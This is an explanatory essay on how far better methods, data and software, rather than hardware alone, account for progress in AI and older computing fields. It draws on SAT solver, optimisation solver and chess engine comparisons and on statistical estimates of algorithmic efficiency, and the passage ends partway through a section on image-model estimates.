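# Do better tools, and not only better hardware, set the pace of AI research?

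## What counts as a tool improvement, and how it misleads a forecast

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are models that developers train by running very large amounts of calculation over text, images and other data. These models have grown more capable for over a decade, partly because developers use more calculation and partly because researchers get more out of each unit of it through better model designs, cleaner data, faster software and, lately, AI assistants that write code and run experiments. Anyone who forecasts AI has to make assumptions about both. The amount of calculation is easier to plot because there are records of chips and budgets, so a forecaster can easily extend the hardware trend and leave everything else at today's level.

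*Compute* is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Training compute* is used to make a given model, while *experiment compute* is used to try out research ideas rather than for the final training run. Experiment compute can be much larger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

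Compute grows because better chips let a dollar buy more operations and because companies spend more dollars. Suppose a dollar bought 1.4 times as much calculation each year and spending rose 3.6-fold. Compute would grow about fivefold, but calling that growth "hardware progress" would be misleading because most of it would come from larger budgets. The distinction matters for a forecast because engineering limits how much chips improve, while investors, revenue and electricity limit spending. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the things that could hold compute back.

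The remaining source of growth is *tool improvement*, meaning any change other than more or faster chips that yields more capability or more research. Much of the literature calls roughly the same thing "algorithmic progress" or "software progress", usually in reference to training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has a page called *AI software progress* that lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques under that name.

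### What a better tool does

Some tools reduce the compute needed for a result. These are *methods*, meaning the algorithms, model designs, data and training recipes that developers use to make a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b (2025) with about as much compute as GPT-3 (2020), but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. The newer model was surely trained on faster chips, but they can't explain the difference, because training both models took about the same number of operations.

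Better data counts as an improvement in methods, although the phrase "algorithmic progress" hides it. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic gains. He points to the labelling firms Scale AI and Surge AI, each with revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he thinks comes from the big AI laboratories. He also says that the older Llama 2 probably beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody wants. So efficiency gains are always measured on a chosen set of tasks, and part of a gain may come from no longer spending compute on learning things that the tests leave out.

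Other tools get more useful work from the same chip. The main example is kernels, the small low-level programs that tell a processor how to carry out the arithmetic. A poor kernel leaves much of the chip idle. Gains from better kernels are limited, because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. These gains can also be classified in two ways. A better kernel shows up as more compute if an analyst counts the operations that chips actually carried out, but as better software if the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed. Either convention works as long as the forecast uses the same one throughout.

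*Research tools*, such as programming frameworks, low-level chip code, evaluation software and AI assistants, let researchers run and interpret more experiments. They affect capability indirectly. A new data filter might halve the compute a model needs, once. An assistant that lets a team test twice as many ideas might change how quickly researchers find such filters, year after year. Suppose methods have been cutting the compute requirement to a third each year, and better research tools double that pace in logarithmic terms. The requirement would then fall to a ninth each year. It is much harder to know whether twice as many experiments would double the pace, since good ideas may get scarcer as researchers use up the easy ones.

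AI assistants are hard to separate from hardware because they need compute to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). A laboratory short of chips has to choose between running experiments and running the assistants that design them. A forecaster who assumes fewer chips should therefore also assume at least somewhat less help from assistants.

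Methods, too, can be hard to separate from compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. The saving is more than thirtyfold only if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, also combine method and compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training, including ones that let a model use more compute while it produces its output. The latter are methods, but they rely on extra compute, which most of the accounting in this field leaves out because it is not training compute.

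### Capability as efficiency times compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 100 units of compute last year takes 25 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times the efficiency and ten times the compute can get results that would have taken forty times the compute with the old methods.

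Cunningham and colleagues write the conventional accounting identity as

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is capability. C needs some care. It is capability on a scale chosen so that, with methods unchanged, it would rise in step with training compute. Doubling C means reaching whatever a doubling of compute would have reached with the old methods, which may or may not feel like a large step to someone using the model.

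Since the two factors multiply, their growth rates add, as long as one takes the rates in logarithms:

growth of C = growth of A + growth of T

If efficiency triples each year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.10. If compute grows fivefold, its rate is 1.61. The rates add up to 2.71, which corresponds to fifteenfold growth. On those figures, tools supply about 41% of the growth and compute the other 59%. Ho's earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, likewise found that efficiency had mattered less than compute scaling over the previous decade. However, this split only divides up the total growth and doesn't show what would have happened to A if T had stayed constant.

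Nobody observes A directly, so researchers usually estimate how much capability would have risen with compute alone, remove that part, and call the remainder efficiency. Economists do the same for whole economies, and call the output growth they can't attribute to labour and capital the Solow residual. The method is reasonable, but the estimate of A includes everything the analyst failed to measure. Suppose capability grew fifteenfold and compute grew fivefold, but the analyst can find records of only a fourfold rise in compute. The analyst will report efficiency growth of 3.75 instead of 3. Such errors are a current concern because Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. The remainder also includes the effect of compute used for a distilled model's teacher, and any gain from training a model to do well on the particular tests in use.

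The left-hand side of the identity also needs a measure, and a common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the index as a statistical fit to results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, with no assumption about compute or release date. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the units are arbitrary and only comparisons between models are meaningful, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. The index behaves more like the logarithm of C than like C itself, so gaining a steady number of points per year corresponds to multiplying effective compute by a constant factor each year.

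The identity C = A × T assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every size of training run. That assumption is probably wrong, though it is unclear how badly. Some methods are *scale-dependent improvements*, whose saving in compute grows with the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained models with old and new methods and concluded that much of the measured progress is of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues regard that as conclusive evidence against the simple identity. Epoch AI gives it considerable weight but does not consider it decisive, because the experiments were small and the conclusion depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

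To show what is at stake, Cunningham and colleagues offer a deliberately extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here an improvement in methods raises capability only while there is enough compute to exploit it. Once A has overtaken T, doubling A again has no effect on C, while doubling T quadruples C as long as A still exceeds T. A laboratory in that position could hire any number of brilliant researchers and see no gain until new chips arrived. Nobody claims that the world works exactly this way, but a forecaster who uses the simple identity assumes that a shortage of compute never limits the gains from better methods.

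### Three errors, one set of figures

The growth rates in the following illustrative example are round numbers, roughly the size of those in the literature, and the identity C = A × T holds exactly.

A forecaster estimates that a future system would need a million times today's training compute if built with today's methods. Compute grows fivefold a year, so she solves 5^n = 1,000,000 and predicts a wait of about 8.6 years. But methods also become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and reaches the target in about 5.1 years. Her forecast is about three and a half years too late, even though she was right about both the compute requirement and compute growth. At these growth rates, holding methods fixed makes the predicted wait about 68% too long for any target.

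A second forecaster avoids that mistake by looking at results. He sees that capability has grown fifteenfold a year and compute fivefold, so he plots capability against compute on logarithmic axes. The slope is 1.68, the ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates (2.71 divided by 1.61), and he concludes that each 1% of extra compute brings 1.68% more capability. The true figure is 1%. His estimate is too high because he attributed the gains from better tools to compute.

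Despite the mistake, his formula fits the past perfectly, and while the old trends last, it also correctly predicts the gain from the next fivefold rise in compute. It fails when compute growth changes. If growth slows to 2.5-fold a year, he predicts a yearly gain of 2.5 to the power 1.68, or about 4.7-fold, which is too pessimistic because the identity gives 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. If growth speeds up to tenfold, he predicts a 48-fold gain when the true gain is 30-fold.

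This mistake is easy to make with real data because models from different years differ in their methods as well as their compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, addresses this by estimating the return to compute only within families of models that share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. That range is wide, given that the rest of the calculation depends on the slope, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope because it is so far from the others.

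A third forecaster distrusts all this and extends the trend in results, predicting that capability will keep growing fifteenfold a year. He is assuming that compute and tools will both keep improving at their past rates, or that any change in one will cancel a change in the other, though he mentions neither and may think he has assumed less than the others. If compute growth slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, capability will grow only 7.5-fold and his forecast will be too fast. The same is true if compute growth holds and efficiency growth drops from threefold to 1.5-fold, and he couldn't tell from the results alone which had happened.

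The table puts the forecasters in the same world, one in which compute growth has slowed to 2.5-fold a year while efficiency still triples.

| How the forecaster reasons | Predicted yearly gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Holds methods fixed | 2.5× | 15.1 |
| Credits all past gains to compute | 4.7× | 9.0 |
| Uses the identity, with efficiency still tripling | 7.5× | 6.9 |
| Extends the past trend in results | 15× | 5.1 |

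Real trend forecasts face this risk in both directions. Ho and colleagues extend the trend in their own index and warn that the extrapolation doesn't account for what drives the trend. They also tested the method on past data and found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the next year, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. They deliberately chose the least favourable date, so the small miss is some reassurance about straight-line forecasts.

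A forecast could miss by more in the other direction. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. If the trend continues, the horizon reaches one month in 2029. When they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as the press reported them in 2025, the date moved to 2033. That result depends on their model of how compute affects tools, which complicates the worked example.

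### Compute and tools rose together

In the example, efficiency kept tripling after compute growth slowed. That may not hold in practice, because researchers need compute to find better methods, and for large tests as well as small ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Some other ideas are useful only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step, for instance, would plausibly have been a waste of time.

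Whitfill and colleagues turn this into a model. They assume that the speed of progress in methods depends on experiment compute, E, and on how far methods have already come:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more experiment compute increases progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When compute has grown steadily for a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the ratio of training to experiment compute also stays constant, all growth rates become proportional to that of compute, so halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of capability.

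Under this model, the forecaster who credited all past gains to compute made a reasonable forecast. Efficiency tripled while compute grew fivefold, so λ/β is 1.10 divided by 1.61, or 0.68. When compute growth slows to 2.5-fold, efficiency growth slows to 2.5 to the power 0.68, or about 1.87-fold. Multiplying this by the 2.5 from compute itself gives a yearly gain of 4.7-fold, the same forecast that earlier looked like a blunder. If this model is correct, his slope of 1.68 accurately describes how compute affects the whole research enterprise, though not how it affects a single training run.

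Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves researchers out and treats experiment compute as the only input to new methods. They call this assumption contestable, and it rules out any self-feeding acceleration from software alone. In an appendix, they add human labour as a second input. Slower compute growth then reduces progress less, provided that labour keeps growing at its old pace. If half of the efficiency growth in the example came from labour and continued unchanged, the yearly gain would be about 5.9-fold, between the 4.7 and the 7.5. AI assistants would count as labour to the extent that they can do researchers' work, but they also need chips.

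Better methods also lead companies to buy more compute. A more capable model brings in revenue or attracts investment, and that money pays for more chips, a loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in the fuller version of their model. A method that helps mainly at large scale gives a company a direct reason to build at that scale. Some of the joint growth in methods and compute may also come from larger budgets, since companies with more money hired more staff and bought more chips. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff at the leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

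Methods may appear to depend on scale partly because of the conditions under which people looked for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to ever larger training runs because such runs were coming. If compute stayed scarce, researchers, or AI systems doing their work, might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Measurements from the years of rapid scaling would then exaggerate how much progress would slow without scaling.

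This makes the role of tools hard to measure, and more data of the same kind won't help. Ho and colleagues note that training compute and new methods are so highly correlated that it is hard to divide the credit between them. Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that it roughly held, but noted that the result would also fit other models. A period in which research continued while compute stayed constant would help. The closest example so far may be the year to early 2026, when, according to Epoch AI, capabilities kept improving without much growth in training compute. However, that covers only the compute used for training runs, and the chips available for experiments were still multiplying.

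## Comparing old and new software on the same machine

Researchers in older computing fields can separate the effects of hardware and software even though hardware keeps changing, because many of their old programs still run. They can test a program from 2000 and one from 2020 on computers from both years, which gives four combinations. Changing only the program or only the computer measures the contribution of each directly, instead of crediting one with whatever improvement the other doesn't explain.

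### Four combinations in SAT solving

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations of old and new software and hardware. A SAT solver looks for a way to set variables to true or false that makes a logical formula true. The study ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, each on both a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and a 2019 computer with a Xeon. Every solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average share of formulas that the solvers finished.

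| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new computer, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But if a formula counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers finishes it, each group solves 124.

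The shares credited to software and hardware also depend on which is upgraded first. Upgrading the computer first adds 13.7 of the total 69.2 percentage points, and the new solvers then add 55.5, so software gets 80% of the credit. Upgrading the solvers first adds 20.5 points, and the new computer then adds 48.7, so software gets only 30%. Both orders are valid, and about half of the gain, 35 points, appears only when the new solvers run on the new computer.

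Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, faced the same problem with image recognition. They used Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Applied to the table, the rule gives software 55% of the credit and hardware 45%.

Forecasting what happens if one factor stops improving requires the separate results for each combination of solver and computer instead. Two decades of better solvers raised the score from 26% to 47% on the old computer, while two decades of better computers raised it to 40% with the old solvers. Holding either factor fixed therefore loses at least 70% of the gain from improving both.

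Even those cells don't quite show what a real hardware freeze would do, because programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a competition for solvers, and finished 195 of the formulas on the new computer. On the old one it finished 77, fewer than the other two modern solvers did on that machine and fewer than siege, a solver from 2003, did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that its tuning for modern hardware contributed. If chips had stopped improving in 1999, programmers would presumably have got more out of a Pentium III, though they would have had less compute for testing their ideas.

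Old programs vary just as much in what they gain from a new machine. Siege solved 37 formulas on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went from 73 to 76.

The set-up somewhat held back both the new hardware and the new software. Fichte and colleagues allowed each solver only 512 megabytes of memory and left out solvers that spread work over several processors, so the 2019 computer couldn't use its full capacity. They also picked formulas that old solvers had some chance of solving, which excluded the hardest modern ones.

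### Solvers for planning problems

Linear programming (LP) finds the best plan under a set of proportional constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds yes-or-no and whole-number decisions, such as which warehouses to open, and is usually much harder. Companies have paid for good solvers for decades, so researchers can compare a long series of dated releases.

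Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured the effects of hardware and software separately. They ran unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7, which was about 20 times faster on average. They also compared the best of the solvers from around 2001 with the best available in 2020, running both on the modern machine. The newer solvers were about nine times faster on linear programming (LP) and 50 times faster on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). Multiplying the hardware and software gains gives total speed-ups of about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MILP. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounted for 58% of the LP gain and 43% of the MILP gain.

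Multiplying the hardware speed-up by the software speed-up assumes that new software helps equally on old and new machines, which was badly wrong for SAT. Koch and colleagues could not check this assumption by running new solvers on the old hardware, because modern 64-bit solvers won't run on it. They did compare the old solver on the old machine with the new solver on the new machine for nine problems, and the speed-ups ranged from 33 to 43,725 times.

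Better software may now reduce some of the benefit of newer hardware in this field. A MILP solver splits a problem into branches and searches them. Most of the recent software improvements reduce the number of branches. Among 339 test problems, the new solvers finished 25 without branching at all, while the old ones finished two that way. Recent hardware, however, mostly offers more processor cores, which solvers use mainly to search more branches at once, so having fewer branches leaves less work for the extra cores.

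The averages also leave out the largest gains, because they cover only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection within 24 hours on the modern machine. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. There is no single speed-up figure for these results, because it depends on the time limit set for the old solvers. Koch and colleagues show that counting each failure as the full time limit gives a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

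More computing power would have solved few of those problems. Only 14 of the test problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a computer twelve times faster would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit. A forecaster in 2001 who extended the hardware trend and assumed fixed software would have been roughly right about how much faster the easy problems would get, but would have predicted that most of the hard ones would stay unsolved.

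The split has also changed over time. Koch and colleagues recount studies by Robert Bixby and co-workers, who tracked the CPLEX solver from 1987 to 2001 and found that faster machines and better algorithms had each made linear programming about a thousand times faster. Over the next two decades, algorithms added a further factor of nine, with little progress in the underlying theory. Ho, reviewing Bixby's work on the decade to 1995, notes that growing computing power had let programmers use more advanced algorithms, so the thousandfold software gain depended partly on hardware.

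*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a much higher estimate, that MILP software alone became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. That is about 76% a year, compared with the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020. Part of the difference may be a real slowdown, since the higher figure includes the 1990s, but the choice of test problems and time limits can also change such figures a lot.

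The interests of whoever does the measuring can also affect the result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 21-year series of LP gains on fixed hardware that outpaced Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of components on a chip. Hernandez and Brown note that the head of Gurobi, a company that sells a solver, designed the test and had a reason to show progress. They also think the test's time limit made the older, weaker solvers look better than they were, which would make the estimate conservative. The study by Koch and colleagues also has an industry connection, since its listed affiliations include Fair Isaac, which makes the Xpress solver.

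### Chess, where the period matters

Chess programs can be compared on a common scale, the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. Adamczewski (2022), in *The relative importance of hardware and software progress*, compared engines at a fixed clock speed. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software in the history of computer chess.

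Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, got a very different answer for recent years. He compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and also compared good home computers from those years. The newer computer was about eight times faster, and the old engine needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the new one. Eightfold is three doublings and 32-fold is five, so by this count software supplied five-eighths of the progress.

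Hippke attributes 50–70% of the improvement to software. Eight times the compute raised the old engine's rating by 189 Elo points. To get hardware's share, he divides that by the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on a public list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. But that gap seems to come from running both versions on equal hardware. If so, it reflects only the software gain, and the hardware gain should be added to it before dividing. Software's share is then 67–77%. All of these estimates rest on games of 30 seconds or less.

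Hardware may have mattered more in the early history of chess engines than it does now. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeatedly halved the compute available to the 2016 version of Stockfish and measured how many rating points it lost each time. At the fastest speeds, going from 17.5 million to 8.7 million positions per move lowered its rating by 14 points. At the slowest, going from 8,500 to 4,300 lowered it by 335. The individual steps are noisy, but the trend is clear. Each doubling of speed added hundreds of points when computers were slow and adds very few now. A study that includes the early years will therefore attribute more of the progress to hardware than one that starts in 2013, even if programmers were equally productive throughout.

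The same experiment shows how well good software could have played on old machines. The 2016 engine, slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer, still played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him that year, and programs on ordinary computers reached his level only around 2006.

However, some modern software is good because its developers designed it for modern computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches to separate this adaptation from general improvement. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own period, and the experimenter finds the least compute with which the new engine can beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to keep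 up. The first result shows how much better the software became at playing on old hardware. The second also includes whatever the new engine gained from being suited to bigger machines. If the new engine needed a hundredth of the old compute, but the old engine needed ten thousand times the new compute, the extra factor of a hundred would be adaptation. Hippke's 32-fold figure comes from giving the old engine more compute, so it includes some adaptation.

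A same-machine test can also miss the compute that went into building the program. In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader who knew Go engines pointed out that the modern engine KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while looking at only one continuation per move. Old engines could not reach that level even on large clusters, so the test would show a huge gain from software. But KataGo relies on a neural network that would have been infeasible to train on the computers of twenty years ago. Recent versions of Stockfish, including the 2021 one in Hippke's test, also use a neural network. Christiano therefore wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more compute to produce than the old engine's developers could have afforded.

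### How widely the pace varies

In most of these comparisons, the gains from hardware and software are within about a factor of two of each other, at least in logarithmic terms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware across SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. That gives software between a third and a half of the total. The research group AI Impacts attributes about half of the progress in both chess and Go to hardware, and calls the chess estimates very noisy.

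These fields may not be typical, though. Researchers measure progress in fields where there has been some and where someone has kept records for decades. AI Impacts notes that surveys of SAT solving show much faster improvement when researchers choose the problems afterwards, and that the physics simulations in its own comparison were picked because they showed large software gains.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed a wider range of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into families that solve the same problem. As Erdil and Besiroglu report, about half of the families had improved little or not at all. The rest typically improved at least as fast as Moore's law, at least for problems of moderate size. Software's contribution to a field can therefore range from nothing to more than the whole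 contribution of hardware, so an average over fields is a poor guide to any one of them.

Improvements in these fields can also depend on problem size. Suppose an old method takes N² steps on a problem of size N, and a new one takes 1,000 × N. On a problem of size 100, the old method needs 10,000 steps and the new one 100,000, so the new method is ten times slower. On a problem of size one million, the new method is a thousand times faster. A researcher whose computer can handle only small problems is right to reject the new method. Researchers adopt it once larger machines can handle larger problems. A comparison on problems of size one million then shows a thousandfold gain from software, even though nobody could have used that gain on the earlier machines.

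### Training AI models

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that machine learning works similarly. They cite Andrej Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), which revisits a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Using the same compute and data, Karpathy added modern training techniques and cut the error rate by more than half. This is the "new software on an old machine" cell, and the new software helped considerably. But when he tried a miniature version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the 1989 network's compute, it performed badly. The Transformer's advantage may therefore depend on scale.

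Both of those tests count operations and ignore how long a chip takes to perform them. The missing quantity is *chip utilisation*, the useful operations that a chip performs as a share of the most it could perform. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second that does 400 trillion useful ones is running at 40%. For much of the remaining time it is waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The compute in a training run is then

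training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Analysts use this formula when a developer hasn't published the number of operations. Erdil and Besiroglu say that analysts often assume a utilisation of 30%. If the true figure rises to 45%, they miss a 1.5-fold rise in compute and mistakenly attribute its effect to better methods.

Actual utilisation may rise little despite the work that goes into it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post on language models, argues that engineers have to work hard just to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger. In one of its examples, a laboratory running at 60% utilisation buys more chips and drops to 40% because of the extra traffic between chips. Its engineers then rewrite the low-level code and get back to 60%.

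If the laboratory had doubled its chips without the rewrite, it would have had 1.33 times its earlier useful compute. With the rewrite, it would have had twice as much. An outsider would see twice the chips at the same utilisation and count the whole change as growth in compute rather than better software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recommends counting it this way, because also counting the rewrite as a 1.5-fold gain in software would imply a threefold improvement when useful compute had only doubled. The post suggests that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, may be double-counting in this way when he estimates algorithmic gains at about fourfold a year. This is a guess about what his estimate includes, and the writer admits to having no experience of training language models.

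The recommendation seems right as bookkeeping, but it means that the hardware trend already includes software progress. A forecaster who held all tools fixed would also have to lower the compute trend, from twofold to 1.33-fold in this example. Extending the usual compute trend while holding tools fixed assumes that engineers keep improving their communication code but stop improving their other tools.

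One way to see what engineers contribute is to keep the hardware and the training set-up fixed and update only the low-level code. The post's guess is that this might bring a 20-fold gain over a hasty first version, and perhaps a threefold gain once the easy improvements have been made. One of the larger single steps was FlashAttention, a faster way for a chip to carry out attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates the words of a text to one another. It works mainly by moving less data in and out of memory. The original version apparently made some training set-ups three times as fast, and sped up others less. A smaller gain came in 2024, when competitors in a speed contest for training a small language model gained 9% just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard programming framework.

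Such gains stop once a given chip is fully utilised. Storing numbers with fewer bits reduces the resources each operation needs, but only down to one bit. The work has to be redone for each new chip, so it can continue indefinitely, but it doesn't add exponential growth of its own to that of hardware.

A rough example suggests how these gains compare with the others. According to figures from Karpathy, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, whereas his small model, nanochat, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible split: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from low-level optimisation and 8 from better data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would account for 28% of the saving and low-level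 optimisation for 14%. These factors are one person's attempt to explain the total saving, and only the total was measured.

Low-level software can also distort comparisons between old and new models. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a researcher who rebuilds an old model today will normally use today's frameworks and libraries, including Nvidia's tuned routines for common operations. The rebuilt model then runs faster than the original could have on the same chip. A comparison in hours or dollars therefore understates how much software has improved. Retraining experiments that count operations avoid this error, but they don't measure gains from low-level software at all.

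Chips in turn influence which methods succeed. Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the chips of its day and a good idea can lose because it doesn't. Graphics processors (GPUs), which developers use to train most large models, are best at dense arithmetic, in which nearly every number in a large table affects the result. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that newer neural network designs owe part of their advantage to relying on this kind of easily parallel calculation.

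Planning solvers were less suited to GPUs because their tables consist mostly of zeros. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs, though *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports increasingly effective use of them for linear programs. For twenty years, progress in solvers had to come from ordinary processors and better algorithms, while machine learning researchers could choose methods to fit a chip that was improving quickly. If GPUs had been poor at dense arithmetic, another design might now be in the Transformer's place, and that design would get the credit for the measured gain from "better algorithms".

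## Statistical estimates from records of trained models

A same-machine test is easy to run on a chess engine, but testing a recipe for training a language model requires training the model again, and only a few companies can afford to do that with the largest models. Most researchers instead compile records of published models, listing each one's release date, training compute, amount of data and test score. They then estimate how much of the improvement in scores the extra compute and data can't explain.

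Researchers estimate progress in methods from these records in two ways. One is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. The other is to fit a formula in which the score depends on compute and release date, and treat the effect of the date as progress in methods. Both use the date as a proxy for whatever developers learned between one model and the next, including how to choose better data.

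### Estimates from before 2025

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) presents the best-known early estimate, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives the details. The benchmark was AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 classified photographs from the ImageNet collection much better than earlier programs had. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of most of the later designs on ImageNet and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, they used its creators' training figures, which showed that it needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have cut the cost of a fixed amount of compute 11-fold.

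Hernandez and Brown therefore didn't have to guess how much compute anyone used, but small choices still changed the result. Many models first reached the target on the 31st pass, when the standard settings cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes. If its creators had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

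The pace also depended on the task. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer beat a three-year-old design with 61 times less compute, almost a fourfold gain per year. OpenAI had only a few such data points and left open whether the trend held for other tasks. It also thought that measuring efficiency at an old task misses most conceptual progress, which happens when a system first does something new.

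Compute grew much faster than efficiency. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute, which also counts gains in efficiency, grew 7.5 million-fold. Better methods account for the remaining factor of 25, or about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Erdil and Besiroglu did no training of their own. They extended an existing list of 124 ImageNet models and fitted this formula to the published results:

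P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(data)

P is the share of pictures that a model labels correctly, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C and D stand for effective compute and effective data. Since the two terms multiply, a shortage of either keeps accuracy low. The year appears in both because better methods might make either resource go further. The speed of progress is the time that the year term needs to add as much to C as a doubling of compute would:

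doubling time = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

With the fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159, this comes to about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months.

They used Shapley values, the rule from the SAT example, to divide the credit for an improvement among algorithms, compute and data. The rule averages each factor's contribution over all six orders in which the three factors can be added.

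Fichte and colleagues measured every combination in their SAT study, but nobody had trained most of the intermediate combinations for image models, such as a 2012 design with 2020 compute. Erdil and Besiroglu had to estimate those scores with their fitted formula, so the shares are only as reliable as the formula.

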